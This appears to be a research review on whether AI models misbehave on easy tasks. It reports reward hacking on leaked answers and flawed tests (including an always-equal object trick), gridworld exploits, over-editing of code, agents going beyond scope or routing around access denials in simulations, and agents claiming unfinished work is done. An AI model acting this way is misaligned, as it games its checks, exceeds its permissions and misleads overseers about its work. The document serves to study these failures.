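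TRACE cuts the reasoning short at several points, as the overthinking experiments did, and records the average reward at each cut. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the fraction of reasoning kept. An honest model that earns nothing until it has written 80% of its reasoning, and full reward after that, would score 0.2. A model that could have copied the answer after the first 10% would score 0.9. TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the average for the same model before training.

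Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a larger model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which is 1 when a detector catches every exploit with no false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on problems with leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1 in mathematics and about 0.6 in programming, while the model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7 in mathematics and less than 0.1 in programming.

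Reasoning length changed in much the same way in models that cheated and models that didn't, so it couldn't be used to detect cheating. The cheating models needed less reasoning but didn't write noticeably less of it, so saving tokens seems unlikely to explain the cheating in the mathematics experiments. The reward there depended only on the answer, and the researchers had selected hard problems, so models could score higher by using the leaked answers. Under the relative-cost account, this is how exploitation arises when effort carries no penalty.

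TRACE is much less suitable for easy tasks, because a model that is more capable than the task requires also reaches its answer early when it works honestly. In the overthinking experiments, accuracy on the easier mathematics problems peaked after just over a fifth of the reasoning. An honest run like that would get a high TRACE score. A more direct test is to change the leaked answer and see whether the model's answer changes with it. Wang and colleagues used this test to identify the real exploits when they checked their detector.

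### Misreading a task and exploiting it

A model that misunderstands a task can also get a high score without doing what people wanted. The gridworlds in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* are simple games with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. Four models played them without being trained on them. The prompt showed a grid of symbols, identified the model's symbol and listed four possible moves. It included no goal, reward or safety rule.

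This makes it hard to call their behaviour exploitation. In the game with the absent supervisor, for example, the models had no information about what the hazard or the supervisor meant. In another game, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 13.26 there and a hidden score of 3.41. A model that never sees the reward can still produce such a gap by heading for whatever looks like a goal.

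*Boat Race* shows this problem more clearly. The agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over one arrow and earned only 9.43 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.07. GPT-5-mini's behavior looks like a classic exploit, but confusion explains it at least as well as a pursuit of points.

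The researchers tested the effect of ambiguity by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told the goal. The researchers conclude from this that the prompt isn't the main problem. Yet one sentence of explanation closed more than half the gap between the two models, and a difference in skill could account for much of the rest.

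Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. In a game that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when the game shut it down, it concluded that it had picked up the item.

The training experiments are better evidence of exploitation because in them the reward shaped the models' behaviour. Smaller Qwen models, with up to 14 billion parameters, were trained on the visible reward alone. In *Boat Race*, the two largest learned to earn about 22 points by going back and forth over an arrow, while their hidden scores ended near zero. All the models had scored very badly on both measures before training, so training on the visible reward produced the exploit.

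Surplus ability is a poor explanation for this result. The models were not more capable than the task required when training began, and completing laps would have earned them about as much visible reward as the exploit did. The researchers think the models could read the grid well enough early on to find a nearby source of points, and training reinforced that before they had tried anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this in the supervisor game but didn't prevent it.

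A penalty for effort can produce similar behavior by mistake, as happened in a game with no hidden score. The agent has to cross an island without falling into the water, and it loses one point per move. Several models seem to have mistaken the water for the goal, since reaching either ends the game. Models lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering, so training made the mistake more common.

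### Learning what the evaluator accepts

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) follows a 14-billion-parameter programming model from misunderstanding to exploitation during training. The model trained on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass any test that compares its output with the right answer by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything.

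At step 40 of training, the model used this trick and thought the result was correct. At step 80, it was unsure. By step 140, it acknowledged that the program didn't solve the problem and submitted it because it would pass the tests. The program was equally wrong each time, but only the last case is clearly exploitation, in the sense of knowingly satisfying the tests instead of doing the task.

To measure this change, Beigi and colleagues repeatedly showed the model the same set of finished programs. For each program, they asked whether it solved the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it and, if it would pass without solving the problem, how. Two AI judges graded the answers. The model began to do well on these questions at about steps 27, 47 and 103 respectively, and frequent exploitation began at about step 164. Isolated exploits came earlier, such as the example from step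 40, so a model can find a loophole by chance before it does well on the questions about the evaluator.

The answers also helped predict what the model would do next. At some points in training, the model exploited the tests less than 5% of the time but often answered all three questions well. Twenty steps later, it exploited them 37% of the time on average. At other points, it already exploited the tests 15–30% of the time but rarely answered all three questions well. Twenty steps after those points, the average was 25%.

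Model size made a large difference:

| Parameters | Known exploits on which the model answered all three questions well | Exploitation rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

Larger models are better at many things, so this comparison alone can't show that understanding the evaluator is what matters. The researchers got stronger evidence by removing the patterns of network activity associated with the three skills. Exploitation fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding test fell only from 61% to 59%. However, the model also failed the training tests more often.

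The problems were not easy for the model. The share of its programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100. It then fell to 12% as exploitation spread, so exploits replaced honest solutions to many problems the model had been able to solve. The relative-cost account explains this without assuming spare capacity, because an exploit that almost always passes earns more reward than honest work that passes half the time.

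These results show that skill helps a model find shortcuts and recognise them as shortcuts. They provide little support for premise 4, because the model used an exploit in place of the honest work instead of finishing that work and then putting effort into the proxy. *BAITBENCH* is better evidence for that premise, even though it includes an instruction never to stop.

A model that predicts an evaluator well doesn't necessarily exploit it. Beigi and colleagues point out that a model can use the same understanding to write programs that solve the problem and pass the tests. The version of Llama 3 they trained did best on the three questions, but it exploited the tests less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size.

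A model can also retain the ability to exploit flawed tests after it mostly stops doing so. When the researchers switched the 14-billion-parameter model to a reward based on the complete tests, exploitation fell from 40% to 3%, but the model still answered the three questions almost as well as before. After they restored the flawed tests, frequent exploitation returned in only 22 steps. A model could therefore learn on hard problems how to satisfy an evaluator, behave honestly on easy ones, and still have the skill when an easy task comes with a flawed check.

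## Errors and unrequested actions on easy work

A model can also go wrong on an easy task without taking a shortcut. When matching forty invoices to payments, it may get one wrong, or match them all correctly and then reorganise the ledger without being asked. Even plain mistakes are relevant to the spare-capacity argument, because a model that puts surplus effort into a proxy should err in the same direction each time, whereas random errors have no consistent direction.

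### Random slips and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error has a direction. They usually asked the same model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

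Suppose two models each match an average of 39 of the 40 invoices to the right payment. One gets the same invoice wrong in the same way on every run. The other has a 1-in-40 chance, on each invoice, of choosing the next payment on the list instead. Both have an average squared error of 0.05 per invoice. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0. The second model's error is 0.00125 bias and 0.04875 variance, so its error-incoherence is 97.5%.

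The firm could catch the second model's slips by running the job several times and comparing the results, but every run would repeat the first model's mistake. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change.

They also tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They measured each question's difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning, since accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer. Larger models did better overall. As the models grew, variance fell faster than bias on the easiest questions, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so the errors became less consistent, although this trend is noisy.

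If the same holds for office work, a strong model that makes a mistake on the invoices will tend to repeat it. Proxy exploitation would also be repeated, because a model that alters the ledger to hide a £12 overcharge would probably do so whenever the situation arose. If errors on easy tasks had become more random as models grew, that would have been evidence against the argument.

But a consistent error doesn't have to serve a goal. A model can learn a false fact, misread an ambiguous question the same way each time, or disagree with a faulty answer key. Such errors are likely to remain even when a model is good enough to stop making random slips. Consistently wrong answers on a multiple-choice test also lower the score, so a model trying to raise its score wouldn't give them.

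Hägele and colleagues also divide bias by its source. A model may fail to do what training rewarded, or training may have rewarded something other than what people wanted. They don't think the second problem was significant in their tests. But they worry that it would become the main source of error where the training objective is badly specified, because the other sources shrink as models improve. An easy task with a flawed checker could be such a case, but their experiments didn't include one.

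The researchers also divided each model's attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the errors in the longer attempts were less consistent. These were hard science questions, so the result may not apply to easy ones. If it does, surplus reasoning makes a model's errors less consistent, which we would not expect if the model were using it to pursue a score.

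### Small bugs and large rewrites

Programming provides the best evidence of models doing more than people ask, because researchers can compare a model's changes with the smallest change that works. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs in each of 400 short, working Python functions. Half of the bugs could be fixed by changing a single token, such as a symbol or a name, and none required changing more than two lines. The researchers call it *over-editing* when a model fixes the bug but changes more code than necessary.

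One function needed only a one-line correction. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and new handling of missing data. The minimal fix and the long one passed the same five tests. Among models that passed the tests on all five attempts at this function, the typical number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

To measure over-editing, Zhu and colleagues compared each working repair with the minimal one:

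excess = share of tokens the model changed − share the minimal repair changes

On average, a repair changed about a fifth more of the function than it needed to (an excess of 0.195). Many of the large edits added defensive checks or replaced a method that already worked. More than a third of them changed what the function returned or how it affected other data, so over-editing can do harm even when the tests pass.

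Difficulty doesn't seem to explain these rewrites. Among the bugs the researchers list as most associated with over-editing, the models were best at fixing a wrong boundary in a slice (a selected stretch of a list). They fixed it 87.4% of the time, but it also had the largest excess, at 0.353. They fixed reversed sort orders only 70.9% of the time, with an excess of 0.239.

This is close to what the spare-capacity argument predicts, since the models did a lot of extra work on small tasks they could usually do. But the extra code passed no additional tests. It was also part of the same answer as the fix, so the models did not add it after finishing the task. Zhu and colleagues think the models behave as if someone had asked for robust code rather than a small repair. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it ended with "Fix and complete my function."

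Adding an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess to 0.131 and raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points. If the models had needed the extra rewriting to succeed, the instruction should have lowered their success rate.

Training had a larger effect. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on similar bugs. With a reward for correctness alone, it produced working repairs with an average excess of 0.189. They then gave failed repairs a reward of −0.2 and working ones a reward of

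0.1 − excess

A working repair with an excess above 0.3 earned less than a failed one. This penalty reduced the average excess to 0.050, and the model fixed slightly more bugs than when rewarded only for correctness. A reward that ignores edit size gives a model no reason to keep its edits small, much as a pass/fail score gives it no reason to stop rechecking solved problems.

### What agents do after their tests pass

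In larger projects, agents can run tests, read the results and keep working. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They traced each block of changed lines to the step that wrote it, then removed one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python problems, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. But 61% of the extra edits were to test files and another 13% were to documentation. On average, about 11% of the agents' blocks of program code were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'.

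That comparison depends on how complete the tests are, because a block that isn't needed to pass them may still do something useful. The researchers also tried a broader definition, which counted a block as needed if the tests required it or if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. On this definition, the agents had more unneeded code than the developers. The researchers also checked the blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests and found that 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by raising an error on some inputs.

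The researchers also tested directly what agents do when a task seems finished. In 4,860 of the SWE-bench runs, the agent's own tests all passed at some point. They took 3,031 patches that agents kept editing after that point and reconstructed each as it was when the tests first passed. These early versions passed the benchmark's tests 97.3% of the time, so the agents had nearly always solved the problem already.

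Agents therefore often keep working on a task they have solved, as premise 3 requires. However, they added only about 2% more code at this stage, from 7,269 blocks in the early versions to 7,419 in the final ones. They had written most of the unneeded code as part of the fix, before the tests first passed.

The agents probably spent much of their later work writing tests, since they wrote most of their tests after the fix. These tests were useful, catching 68.1% of the 1,962 artificial bugs that Goel and colleagues put into the repaired programs, compared with 45.6% for the older tests in the same files. The agents' tests also caught more than a fifth of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed.

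Writing tests couldn't have improved the agents' results, because the benchmark discards changes to test files before grading. The models may have learned to write tests from training in which tests affected the reward, or from examples of good programming. Either way, most of the extra effort here went into work a developer might want.

Comparisons between models give mixed results. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's success rate was unrelated to how much unneeded code it wrote. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, the models that solved more problems also wrote more unneeded code. The DeepSWE result doesn't clearly link over-editing to surplus ability, because the tasks mostly involve building new features and are much larger than a small bug fix. Its tests also cover less of what the code needs to do, and about a fifth of the code in even the developers' patches was classed as unneeded.

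### Acting outside the task

Agents can also take actions nobody requested, such as making a purchase or using access they were given for another purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The researchers made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution.

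GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of these tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. Unauthorised transactions were the most common problem for both. With OpenAI's default instructions on when the model must ask for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

OpenAI also simulated how Astra would handle more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff. In rare cases, Astra used privileged access without clear approval or gave an automated process more permissions than it needed. OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mainly to the model being too eager to complete the task and interpreting instructions too permissively. On this account, the model oversteps because it is trying to finish its task, not because it has effort left over after finishing.

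Another test blocked the models with a restriction, such as a message denying access, and recorded whether they looked for a way around it. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These models were also still trying to finish their assigned tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action in the institute's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A pre-release version completed an unrequested cyberattack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

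These attacks caused no harm outside the simulation. AISI had switched off the safeguards designed to block them, and it warned that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra also often asked for permission, and it sometimes took the automatic reply, which told it to use its best judgement, as approval. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes went ahead even after reasoning that an action was out of scope, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

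AISI's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra oversteps less than Sol, but the tests measure different things. Completing an attack requires skill as well as willingness, so some of the gap between the models may reflect Astra's greater ability.

The AISI result is weak evidence about easy work. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* says the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the task was neither easy nor finished. IT Brief UK reports that AISI attributed an earlier incident to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were also working on very hard or impossible tasks.

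One of these cases fully fits the spare-capacity argument only if the task was well within the model's ability, the model had already done it, and the extra action raised a score.

| Case | Well within the model's ability? | Already done? | Did the extra action raise a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rewrites of functions with small bugs | Usually | No, the model wrote the extra code with the fix | No |
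| Edits after an agent's own tests first pass | For some tasks | Nearly always | No sign of it |
| Unintended outcomes in OpenAI's workplace tests | OpenAI doesn't say | Apparently not | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Out-of-scope attacks in AISI's simulations | No | No | Unclear |

None of them meets all three conditions. The closest are the edits Goel and colleagues studied and the *EvilGenie* runs in which Gemini solved a problem and then deleted the test script. In both cases the model kept working after it had succeeded, but it had no higher score to reach.

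### Stopping too soon

Some agents have the opposite problem and stop before they finish. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. Opus 4.6 was better but still had the problem.

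For example, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations. The researcher told the model that it was working on its own and should be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so. The skipped parts were usually the harder ones, or those where it was difficult to tell whether the work was complete. The agents' final reports often contained long lists of achievements, sometimes with tick marks. When the researcher asked an agent directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

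These agents saved effort on the task, but they also produced reports that made the work look complete. If people or AI judges grade the work by reading the reports, making it look complete is proxy exploitation. This doesn't require spare capacity, and some of the agents left capacity unused. Opus 4.6 can handle a million tokens in one session, but it tended to stop early once a session reached around 500,000 to 700,000. A model that put all its spare capacity into its task or its score would have kept going.

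The researcher suspects that training on hard-to-check work rewarded models for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious. Training may also have rewarded finishing early, or taught models to avoid running out of room. This could explain why Opus 4.5 failed in such a consistent way, although Hägele and colleagues found that errors on hard tasks tend to be inconsistent. Their tests had clear right answers, whereas a grader may not notice that part of a research project is missing. A flawed reward could teach a model to repeat the same mistake.

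The post disputes a common view among people who work at AI companies, that current models really try to do what they should. One possible reply is that few people use models for long autonomous runs on unusual, difficult tasks, and the researcher agrees that such runs make the problem more common and easier to see. People who work closely with a model on ordinary programming should encounter it much less. Some users also told the researcher that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less, though it is less competent at loosely specified tasks.

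Another reply is that some of these failures show a lack of ability rather than misalignment. The researcher accepts that it is often hard to tell which one caused a failure, and doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging the work or pursuing a single hidden goal. But a model that readily admits it hasn't finished probably had the information it needed to say so in the first place.

Early stopping is less of a concern for simple invoice work because forty matches take up little of a model's available space, and a person can quickly see whether any are missing. The researcher also finds that early stopping is more common when models work near their limits.

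False reports can still occur on simple tasks if the model lacks something it needs. In one OpenAI test, the model got a request that normally requires a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra did. It also misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra in programming tasks that OpenAI had chosen to encourage dishonesty.

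The researcher expected improvements like these and put a 70% chance on the problems in the post being greatly reduced within a year, on work of similar relative difficulty. But a new model may not improve on the last one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and accurately telling users what it had done.
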